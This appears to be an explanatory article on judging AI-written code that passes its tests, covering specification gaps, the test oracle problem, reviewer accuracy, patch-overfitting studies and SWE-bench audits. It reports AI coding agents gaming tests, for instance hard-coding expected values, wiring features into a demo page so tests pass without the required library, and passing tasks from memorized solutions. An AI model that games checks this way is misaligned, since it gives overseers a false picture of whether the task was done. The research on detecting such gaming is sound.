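# Human and automated review of AI-written code that passes its tests

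## What a passing test suite leaves undecided

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a software project, edit its files, run commands and keep revising until the job is done or its budget runs out. Users usually give it a written task and a test suite, which is a set of checks that run the project's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Agents now routinely produce changes that pass every test, but someone still has to decide whether each change does what the team needs. Teams have long relied on code review for this, in which someone other than the author examines a change before the team adds it to the shared code.

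The volume of code strains that arrangement. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers. In teams that had adopted AI heavily, the time spent reviewing each pull request (a code change submitted for review before merging) rose by 91%. A common response is to add a second model to review the first one's code.

Once the tests pass, any reviewer still has to determine whether the written task and its tests match what people need, and whether the code works on inputs that no test tries. Reviewers can often answer the second question from the code itself, but they usually need information from people to answer the first.

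### From requirement to tests

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the standard vocabulary for this in the 1990s. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of control software for a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that nobody should enter without paying and anyone who has paid should be allowed in. The requirement concerns visitors, but the computer can't sense when one has entered. It senses coins and pushes on the barrier, and it controls a lock. A specification, in Jackson and Zave's sense, mentions only events that the machine shares with its surroundings and constrains only events that the machine controls. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives one for a similar turnstile at a park: if visitors have inserted more coins than the barrier has made turns, the barrier is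 unlocked.

A turnstile can meet that specification even if people get in by climbing over the fence. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only under certain assumptions about the world, in this case that the barrier is the only way in. Godfrey and colleagues make the same point with a traffic light. A light that never shows green in both directions at once prevents collisions only if drivers obey it and their cars work.

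Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, carry this scheme over to software written by agents. They write R for the requirement, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment and P for the program. A correct development satisfies two conditions:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

The first condition means that any system that meets the specification fulfills the requirement, if the assumptions hold. The second means that the program meets the specification. A test suite T is a finite set of pairs, each with an input and a rule for judging the output. Because T samples a small part of the possible inputs, many more programs pass it than meet the specification. Sion and April identify four gaps along this chain.

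| Gap | Where it lies | What can close it, according to Sion and April |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Between what people need (R) and the written specification (S) | A person's approval of what the software must demonstrate; checking can at most bring ambiguities to light |
| Conformance | Between the specification (S) and the program (P) | Checking the program against the specification |
| Evaluation | Between the tests the builder can see and the specification (S) | Keeping the deciding tests from the builder |
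| Model | Between the assumptions (W) and conditions in production | Evidence from the running system |

So checking against a specification can close only the conformance gap, and tests close it only partly. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that tests verify a specification on finitely many inputs, and only a proof covers all inputs.

The evaluation gap arises because an agent that works until the visible tests pass is in effect optimizing for those tests. Sion and April measure the gap as the probability that a program passes the visible tests minus the probability that it passes held-out tests, which cover the same task but are hidden from the code's author. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of difference to measure reward hacking, or gaining the measured reward without doing the intended task.

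### A shop's shipping rule

Suppose a shop's specification states that orders of 50 euros or more ship free and that others cost 5 euros to ship. The test suite tries two totals. For 60 it expects a charge of 0, and for 20 a charge of 5. One program that an agent might submit is this:

```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total == 60 else 5
```

Another is this:

```
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
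```

Both programs pass the tests, but the one that checks whether the total is exactly 60 charges 5 euros on an order of 75, which violates the specification. Programmers call this test overfitting, meaning that the code passes the given tests without implementing the general behavior they sample. Anyone who reads the comparison can see the fault, and a held-out test at 75 would also expose it.

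The program that compares the total with 50 is general, and it handles 50, 75 and 49.99 as the specification directs. But a customer might fill a basket worth 55 euros and apply a 10-euro voucher. If the checkout passes 55 to the function, the order ships free. That is wrong if the shop meant the total after discounts, because the customer should then have paid 5 euros for shipping. Neither the code nor the specification shows which total the shop meant. A careful reviewer can help by noticing that "orders of 50 euros or more" has two readings, but somebody at the shop has to choose between them.

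The same example also illustrates the model gap. If the real checkout passes amounts in cents, a 20-euro order arrives as 2,000 and ships free, even though the function, its specification and its tests all agree.

Even simple requests can have the same kind of ambiguity as the voucher example. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it might drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Models typically write the version that keeps one copy, which returns the wrong result for this list if the user wanted repeated numbers dropped entirely.

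Tests can also miss violations of requirements that the specification states explicitly. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a reusable library. In 12 of the runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests as they worked and see which tests failed, but they could not see the tests' source. The tests had to exercise the table through a demonstration page, since a library shows no behavior until an application uses it. In 7 of the 12 runs, the agent put at least one of four audited functions, such as sorting or row selection, directly into the demonstration page and either left the library's version unused or never wrote it. All seven runs passed at least 221 of the 222 tests. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code in one of them, all 29 resizing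 tests still passed. The written task had required reusable building blocks, so these runs did not meet the specification, and a reader of the code could find that failure.

### The test oracle problem

More tests can fill the gaps in a thin test suite, but each one needs an expected result. For the shipping function, one could add a test for a basket of 55 euros with the voucher. Whoever writes it has to know whether the shop intended the result to be 0 or 5.

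A test oracle determines whether an observed result is correct, and the difficulty of obtaining one is called the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Some real oracles come from a formal specification, and others from an earlier version of the program. A few faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without a specification. When none of these methods can settle whether a result is correct, a person who knows what the software is for has to judge it.

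Language models are better at writing test inputs than oracles, which determine the correct output for each input. *Nexus* (2025) includes a small study in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from that year, wrote tests from descriptions of programming tasks. Among its incorrect tests for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, 89% had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. A test with a wrong expected output is a false oracle, which encodes a misreading of the specification and so fails correct code.

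A model that writes tests after reading the code may record what the code does as what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests generated from faulty code inherited its faults, and their detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%. For the shipping function, an agent that had assumed totals before discounts would write a voucher test with 0 as the expected result, and its program would pass. Other tests barely check the result. In *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of pull requests written by agents, the share of new test files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent.

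Asking a person to judge whether a test expects the right result helps less than one might hope. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a model-written assertion about what the function returns, and asked whether the assertion was right. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Poor explanations beside the assertion raised their confidence.

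The form of the question may matter. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a given output for that input is right. In the shop example, it would pick something like the voucher basket and ask whether shipping should be free. In a study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they correctly evaluated AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but judging a concrete case is easier than auditing a logical formula, and TiCoder puts that case to the only person who can decide it.

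### Three kinds of reviewer

Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* tells reviewers to look at a change's design, functionality, complexity and tests, among other things. For functionality, reviewers check whether the code behaves as its author likely intended and whether that behavior is good for users. The second check goes beyond the specification to what users need. In practice, finding faults is only part of a review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli, 2013) found that reviews at Microsoft were less about defects than developers expected.

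A human reviewer reads the change, may run it, and brings knowledge that isn't in any file, such as how the shop's accountants treat vouchers. If the reviewer doesn't know enough to judge the change, they can ask someone.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives the task and the code and returns a verdict. The simplest kind doesn't run the code and has to work out from the text what it would do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku reviewed a faulty function for the greatest common divisor. Haiku showed that when called on 35 and 21, the function would call itself on 14 and 21, then keep repeating that second call forever. It also proposed a fix, which passed the tests.

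A reviewer that runs code can observe some of what it would otherwise have to predict. Shen and colleagues gave their reviewing models a sealed copy of the project with the change applied, and let them read files, execute commands, and write and run their own tests. The models had no internet access and could not see the scoring tests or the developers' fix. Such a reviewer could call the shipping function with 75 and see that it returns 5. It could also run the function on the voucher basket, but that would show only what the function returns. The correct result has to come from the specification or the shop, and an automated reviewer that cannot contact anyone at the shop has to guess or leave the point open.

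### What a clean review is worth

Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer catches. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reported faults that are real. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 changes that pass their tests are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 good ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
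| Good changes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The review catches 60 of the 100 wrong changes, a recall of 60%. Of the 105 changes it flags, 60 are wrong, a precision of 57%, so a little over four in ten alarms are false. Of the 895 changes it clears, 40 are wrong, or 4.5%. A clean review therefore roughly halves the chance that a passing change is wrong, which was 10% before the review.

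That benefit depends on how many of the incoming changes are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 changes are wrong and the reviewer is exactly as good as before, it catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 35 correct changes. Precision rises to 84%, but the share of cleared changes that are wrong also rises, to about 15% (120 of 785).

Reviewers' measured accuracy varies greatly with what they review. Farrag had six models judge short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, about 65% of the rejected programs would have bugs, as would only about one in a thousand of the accepted ones.

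Shen and colleagues tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written changes to Django, a large web framework. At its most careful setting, the best model still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Pooled across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews and correct changes in 27 of 315. Shen and colleagues count about 16.7% of passing Django changes as wrong. At that share, the pooled rates imply that about 11% of the changes the reviewers accept would still be wrong.

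The two studies differ in program size and in many other ways, so no single difference explains the contrast. But the buggy programs in Farrag's set fail their tests, and a team that runs its tests would reject them before review. The changes that reach a reviewer look more like the Django sample.

All these rates depend on knowing which changes are wrong, which is the oracle problem again. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often reject correct code, and do so more often when asked to explain and repair it. From the results under that richer prompt, Farrag computed an average false-rejection rate of 60.7%. The rate for newer models, scored in the original way, was 20.3%. Farrag then found that the released checking code for one of the benchmarks defined its assertions but never called them, and that 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the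 labels were defective. The 5.9% is the rate after correcting the labels on the audited programs.

Shen and colleagues rechecked their own labels and changed eleven of the 90. They relabeled seven "wrong" changes as correct because the failing test required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and an eighth because the test itself was broken. They relabeled three "correct" changes as wrong because each failed on an input that no test covered. Of the 55 changes still labeled wrong, 32 failed a test that may check something the task does not require. Without those 32, the finding that greater effort catches more wrong changes no longer holds for any of the three models.

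## How well people judged code before AI agents wrote it

By the early 2010s, before large language models, researchers in automated program repair had built tools to search for a patch, or set of edits, that made a faulty program pass every test in its test suite. At first they counted any such patch as a repair. Other researchers then investigated whether the patches were any good, and their work provides some of the most detailed evidence on how well people can judge a change that already passes its tests.

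In these studies, the tools were much cruder than today's agents, and nobody reviewed code written by a language model.

### GenProg and the patches that passed

The best-known of these tools was GenProg, which repaired programs written in C. It had no description of what a program was for. It needed at least one failing test to demonstrate the bug, and passing tests to represent the behavior worth keeping. GenProg concentrated on statements that ran during the failing tests, and gave ten times the weight to those that no passing test ran. It made random edits at these statements by deleting one, or by inserting or substituting a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program. It kept the edited versions that passed the most tests, recombined and edited them again, and stopped when one passed the whole suite.

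*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) tested GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. It reported repairs for 55 defects. The computing cost $403, or $7.32 per successful repair.

GenProg produced 318 distinct patches for those 55 defects when Le Goues and colleagues let every search run to the end. They had not inspected all of the patches by hand, and they left a study of patch quality to future work. They wrote that developers would have to inspect and validate the patches before using them. They also compared two patches with the fixes people wrote. In one case, Python's developers had fixed a date-handling bug by removing 17 lines of special processing and the dictionary those lines used. GenProg deleted the same 17 lines and left the dictionary in place, unused but harmless.

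Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined GenProg's patches and the scripts that had tested them. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch eliminated the defect. Few of GenProg's patches were even plausible.

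| GenProg patches | Number of patches | Defects with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

The drop from 414 to 110 came from faulty test oracles. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For PHP, the test harness ran its checking script with the patched PHP interpreter, so a bad patch could crash the checker, and the harness counted that crash as a pass.

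The drop from 110 to 5 is the relevant one for review because all 110 patches passed their tests. Qi and colleagues studied each patch in context and compared it with the developers' version. For every patch they called incorrect, they had a test that exposed the fault. They acknowledged that correctness can be hard to determine, or even to define, but wrote that the intended behavior was clear for all of these defects.

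Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a single inserted statement that made the program return or exit early. Deletion often worked because only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass and broke nothing the suite could detect. One libtiff defect was a badly coded check for integer overflow. The check fired wrongly in one test, and no test required it to fire on a real overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code.

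Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects, against GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3, against GenProg's 2. They also reran GenProg with repaired test scripts and new tests that caught its earlier mistakes. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After they added tests to catch those too, GenProg found no patches.

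No one published these numbers for three years, even though people had been looking at the patches. According to Qi and colleagues, Le Goues and colleagues discussed two patches in detail, of which one was among the few correct ones and the other had needed annotations from a person. An earlier study had asked developers questions about maintaining patched code, and found that they answered as accurately for GenProg's patches as for human-written ones, with less effort. Qi and colleagues saw no indication in that study that any of the developers had thought the patches incorrect. A reviewer can answer maintenance questions well and still miss that the code is wrong, particularly when extra edits hide the fact that a patch only deletes something.

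### Overfitting on held-out tests

Qi and colleagues wrote many of their exposing tests after seeing the patches. In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting with tests created independently of the patches. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's text, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other from a model solution, choosing inputs so that every branch of the solution ran. Smith and colleagues gave the repair tools one suite and held out the other.

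When GenProg worked from the instructor's tests, its median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. A second tool, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. If the faulty program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

One of the assignments asked for the median of three numbers, and a student's attempt returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. With the generated suite as its guide, GenProg produced a patch with this rule in it:

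```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first and no earlier condition has returned a value. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first. It calls the function on 2, 0 and 1, where the third number is the median. The patched function passes all six tests, but when called on 6, 2 and 8, it returns 8 instead of the median, 6. The instructor's suite includes that case, which the student's original program handled correctly.

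Patches that the tools found with the instructor's test suite did much better on the held-out tests than patches they found with the suite generated by KLEE. The instructor had divided up the possible inputs by reading the assignment, while KLEE's tests were based only on the branches of one solution. However, the assignments were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, and written requirements are rarely as clear as those for a beginners' course.

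The students also overfitted to the instructor's tests. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many tests had passed, but not which inputs the tests used. Their final programs often failed held-out tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools, even though the students had read the assignment and the tools could not. Beginners who work toward a test score can evidently overfit about as much as a random search does.

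### Thirty-five developers and 189 patches

Once researchers accepted that passing tests did not prove a patch correct, they needed another way to judge correctness. Some compared each patch with the developers' fix, often judging patches from tools they had built themselves. Others generated new tests and counted a patch as correct if it passed them. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked both methods against outsiders' judgments.

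The researchers took 189 patches that eight repair tools had produced for 13 real projects, and recruited 35 professional developers with an average of three and a half years' experience. Five developers judged each patch. A web page showed them the tool's patch next to the reference patch, which was the project developers' own fix, along with the source files, the failing tests and their output. They answered yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent.

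All five gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62%). A majority agreed on a verdict for 187, and Le and colleagues used that verdict as the standard. The table compares the other judgments with it. The split-vote column is calculated from their published counts.

| Majority verdict | Patches | All five agreed | At least one developer gave the opposite verdict | Tool authors gave the opposite verdict | Generated tests exposed a difference |
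|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 152 | 95 | at least 20 | 10 | 51 |
| Correct | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

By the usual statistical measures, this is substantial agreement. Still, about one in three good patches had at least one developer out of five who would have rejected it, and about one in seven bad patches had at least one who would have accepted it. A project that relies on a single reviewer gets only one of those five votes and can't tell whether the other developers would have agreed.

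Some of the dissent was carelessness that a second look could correct, but some reflected disagreement about how much difference between patches matters. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning that they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, another had spotted a small difference that other people might ignore, and the third thought the two patches had similar intentions.

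The tool authors' labels agreed well with the panel's. They matched on 105 of the 118 unanimous patches, and the authors had recorded no verdict for seven of the other 13. In the remaining six, the authors had accepted a patch that all five developers rejected. Measured against the majority verdicts, the authors showed little sign of leaning either way. They accepted 10 of 152 incorrect patches (7%) and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones (6%). The six unanimous disagreements may look like the leniency toward one's own field that researchers had worried about, but the authors had far more incorrect patches than correct ones to misjudge. These authors had published their labels, though, and Le and colleagues warned that unpublished labels might be worse.

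Automatically generated tests made the opposite kind of error. Le and colleagues used DiffTGen, which looks for inputs on which the patched program and the developers' fixed version behave differently, and Randoop, which builds random sequences of calls and records what the fixed version does. DiffTGen identified 27 patches as incorrect and Randoop 31. Together they caught 51, about a third of those that the majority judged incorrect, and they never flagged one that the majority judged correct. Failing these tests was therefore strong evidence that a patch was incorrect, but passing them was only weak evidence that it was correct. The generators also caught four patches that the authors had accepted or left undecided.

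*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports a much higher detection rate for generated tests, which identified 72% of the overfitting patches in its collection. The tests also exposed ten patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct, and those researchers confirmed all ten mistakes. The two studies used different patches and put different amounts of effort into generating tests, so neither 72% nor the earlier study's figure of a third is the true recall of generated tests. In both studies, though, tests found errors that careful people had made while comparing two short pieces of code.

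Both kinds of generated test take their expected results from a corrected version of the program, so they assume that the oracle problem, knowing what the correct output is, has already been solved. Researchers studying old bugs have a corrected version to use, unlike a team that has just received a new change.

### Reading code with known faults

Le and colleagues had to rely on the majority's judgment of which patches were wrong. Experimenters who already know where the faults are can directly measure how many a reader finds, and researchers ran such experiments decades before automated repair. In *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs using three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what each piece of the program did and combined these into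 a description of the whole. In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification, including boundary values. In structural testing, they chose inputs so that every statement ran at least once.

Basili and Selby compared how many faults each technique found, how much effort it took to find them, and which kinds of fault turned up. An experiment like this measures reading under good conditions. The readers followed a demanding procedure on small programs, which is different from skimming a large change between meetings.

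Security faults are harder to find by reading code, because vulnerable code usually does what its users expect until somebody attacks it. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, gave developers a web application with known vulnerabilities and asked them to find them. Research on security review, including studies of real review comments, suggests that developers can recognize certain well-known faults, such as cross-site scripting, but that review is not very effective at catching security problems overall.

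In everyday reviews, where no faults are planted, most of what reviewers report is not about how the code behaves. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 findings from nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. Three-quarters had no effect on the software's visible functionality, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports almost the same split, 75 to 25, for more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects.

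This ratio describes what reviewers found, not how many functional faults they missed, so it cannot be used to compute recall. Developers have usually tested a change before review, which removes some of the functional faults and leaves the untidy code for the reviewer. Maintainability is worth having, but a reviewer can leave many sensible comments on a change without having checked whether it works, and a team that counts comments will not notice.

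### What carries over to AI-written code

GenProg stopped at the first patch that passed its tests, even if the patch was wrong. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass can fail in the same way, and later audits of coding agents' passing patches also found incorrect ones.

GenProg's error rate does not apply to AI agents. Of its 110 plausible patches, 105 (95%) were wrong, compared with about 16.7% of the agents' Django changes that Shen and colleagues examined. GenProg could only delete statements and copy existing ones, and it had no description of the task, while an agent reads the task and writes new code. Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 fixes that people made to operating systems in GenProg's day, of which 14% to 24% were incorrect. These three error rates were measured differently, but the agents' rate looks much closer to the human programmers' than to GenProg's.

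About four in five patches in the sample that Le and colleagues used were incorrect, so a developer who rejected every patch would have agreed with the majority 81% of the time. By contrast, someone who reviews an agent's passing changes will mostly read good code and has to stay alert for the occasional wrong change. Those wrong changes are probably also harder to spot. A patch that removes a security check looks suspicious to anyone who knows what the check was for, whereas an agent's wrong change may look like a reasonable implementation of the task.

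The 35 developers also had the right answer on the screen beside the patch, which reviewers seldom have. Without it they would probably have agreed less. But they were unfamiliar with the code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that their consensus is an external reference and gives no direct access to the unwritten specification. A project's maintainers should know more of that specification, which ought to help them, although maintainers who judged AI-written changes in 2026 also disagreed with one another.

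These studies provide almost no evidence on whether the requirement was right. Le and colleagues asked whether a patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, and so took the fix as the definition of what people wanted. The GenProg benchmark did much the same. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of its 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in what the software did rather than bugs. In those cases the program became "wrong" because somebody decided it should behave differently, and a reviewer could not have discovered that decision by reading the old code.

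Automated checkers from this period need the most caution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a re-evaluation of nine of them on 1,988 plausible patches from another repair tool, of which only 83 were correct. Checkers that relied on similarity or learned patterns did worse on the new patches than they had before, and those that ran the code sometimes rejected correct patches when the edits were complex. *Decided or Open?* (2026) also notes that the measured accuracy of such checkers varies with the projects, the tools and the mix of patches. Accuracy varied even within this one field, where most patches were a few lines long. An agent's change can span many files, so anyone using one of these checkers on it would first have to measure the checker's accuracy again.

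## The SWE-bench audits: whether requirements and tests were right

Benchmarks for AI coding agents, much like the GenProg studies, count a change as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. When a capable agent fails, either its code is wrong or the task is faulty. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and others had engineers and models review more than 2,400 of these tasks to find out how many were faulty. The reviewers judged specifications and tests instead of code, and these audits are the largest body of evidence on whether a reviewer can tell that a task's specification or tests are wrong.

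### How a merged fix becomes a task

The best-known of these benchmarks is *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. It has 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each problem is based on an issue, which is a bug report or request posted to the project, and the pull request that resolved it. The benchmark includes only pull requests that changed the project's tests and were merged by its maintainers.

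The benchmark splits each pull request into the code changes, which become the reference patch, and the new or modified tests, which help grade the agents. An agent receives the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the reference patch or the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. It must also pass a set of tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

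Developers wrote those tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, so the tests can depend on decisions that aren't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A developer could respond by making the option work or by removing it. The project's developers kept the option temporarily and added a warning that it would be removed. The test requires the exact text of that warning, including the version numbers. They agreed on the wording in the pull request's discussion, which the agent can't see, so OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

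### The 2024 review

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems. Applicants had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled by hand. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know the code. Three developers labeled each problem separately.

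OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gave developers two main questions. The first was whether the issue was clear enough for an experienced engineer, who had the code but couldn't ask for clarification, to make a meaningful attempt. The developers had to answer from the issue's text, without reading the discussion below it. For the second, they saw the reference patch and the tests, and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass.

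| Score | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | Every correct solution would pass |
| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions would pass, but some unusual ones might not |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions would fail |
| 3 | The task is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

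The second question is only about tests that reject good code. The developers could report tests that accept bad code under a general question about other major problems, but nobody asked them to look for such tests.

OpenAI took the worst of the three scores on each question and dropped every problem with a 2 or 3 on either. At least one developer had flagged the issue text in 38.3% of the problems and the tests in 61.1%. Counting problems with other major flaws, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the sample. From the rest it chose 500, favoring those that would take an engineer more than an hour, and released them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. The agents' average scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed many unfair problems and not just hard ones.

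OpenAI acknowledged that removing a problem over a single objection was strict and had probably excluded some sound problems. It also published the labels, so others could check how far the developers agreed. *SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was about 0.2 for the clarity of the issue and 0.41 for the tests. By a common rule of thumb, labels with an alpha below about 0.67 are unreliable.

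Bhatia and colleagues had also tried labeling tasks themselves, with seven researchers applying OpenAI's questions to 840 similar tasks from another collection. All seven had at least three years of professional development experience. Each task took 20 to 40 minutes, and the researchers' agreement stayed below 0.67 in all seven weeks. Their agreement about tests was higher in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth, and lowest in a week dominated by a project they knew poorly. The team concluded that labeling on this scale is impractical without developers who contribute to each project.

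The 35 developers in the study by Le and colleagues agreed with each other much more, but they were comparing two patches. Judging whether a text is clear, or whether a test is fair to solutions nobody has written yet, may be harder.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 81% and rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed tasks. In an earlier outside estimate, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) put the share of flawed tasks in the benchmark at 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. They then assumed a similar rate among other tasks that few systems solved.

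OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported material flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks. The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

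| Type of flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand implementation details that the task does not state | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functionality that the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declared `a` to be a string but gave it an empty default value, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

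An agent can fix this by making the program read the hint when it works out a variable's type. Pylint's developers put that logic into a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. If an agent writes the same logic under another name or inside an existing function, the import fails and Python reports an error before any of the file's tests can run. The agent then fails the task even if its diagrams are exactly what the user asked for, and nobody could find out why by reading its code.

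The example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One pull request fixed three problems in the same function. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 review, so all three developers must have scored both the issue and the tests of each one at 0 or 1. The instructions had warned them about tests that rely on a new function name from the reference patch. Pylint's tests rely on such a name, `get_annotation`, and the three developers either missed this or thought it would make only unusual solutions fail.

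The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to all 500. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests make a model fail, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

Some of the other tasks may have the same flaws, because models can pass an unfair test if they memorized the developers' solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce some tasks or solutions from memory.

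Even 16.4% is well above the range that Brand and Denain had estimated. But when maintainers checked a small sample for the evaluation organization METR (2026), they found that the tests rejected valid patches on only one of 27 issues. These groups examined different tasks and may have used different standards to distinguish unfair tests from demanding ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't compare the verdicts or check for disagreement the way Bhatia and colleagues did with the 2024 labels.

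### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, whose makers had tried to prevent these mismatches. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 tasks from 11 projects are public. They built each task from two consecutive saved versions of a project, before and after a change.

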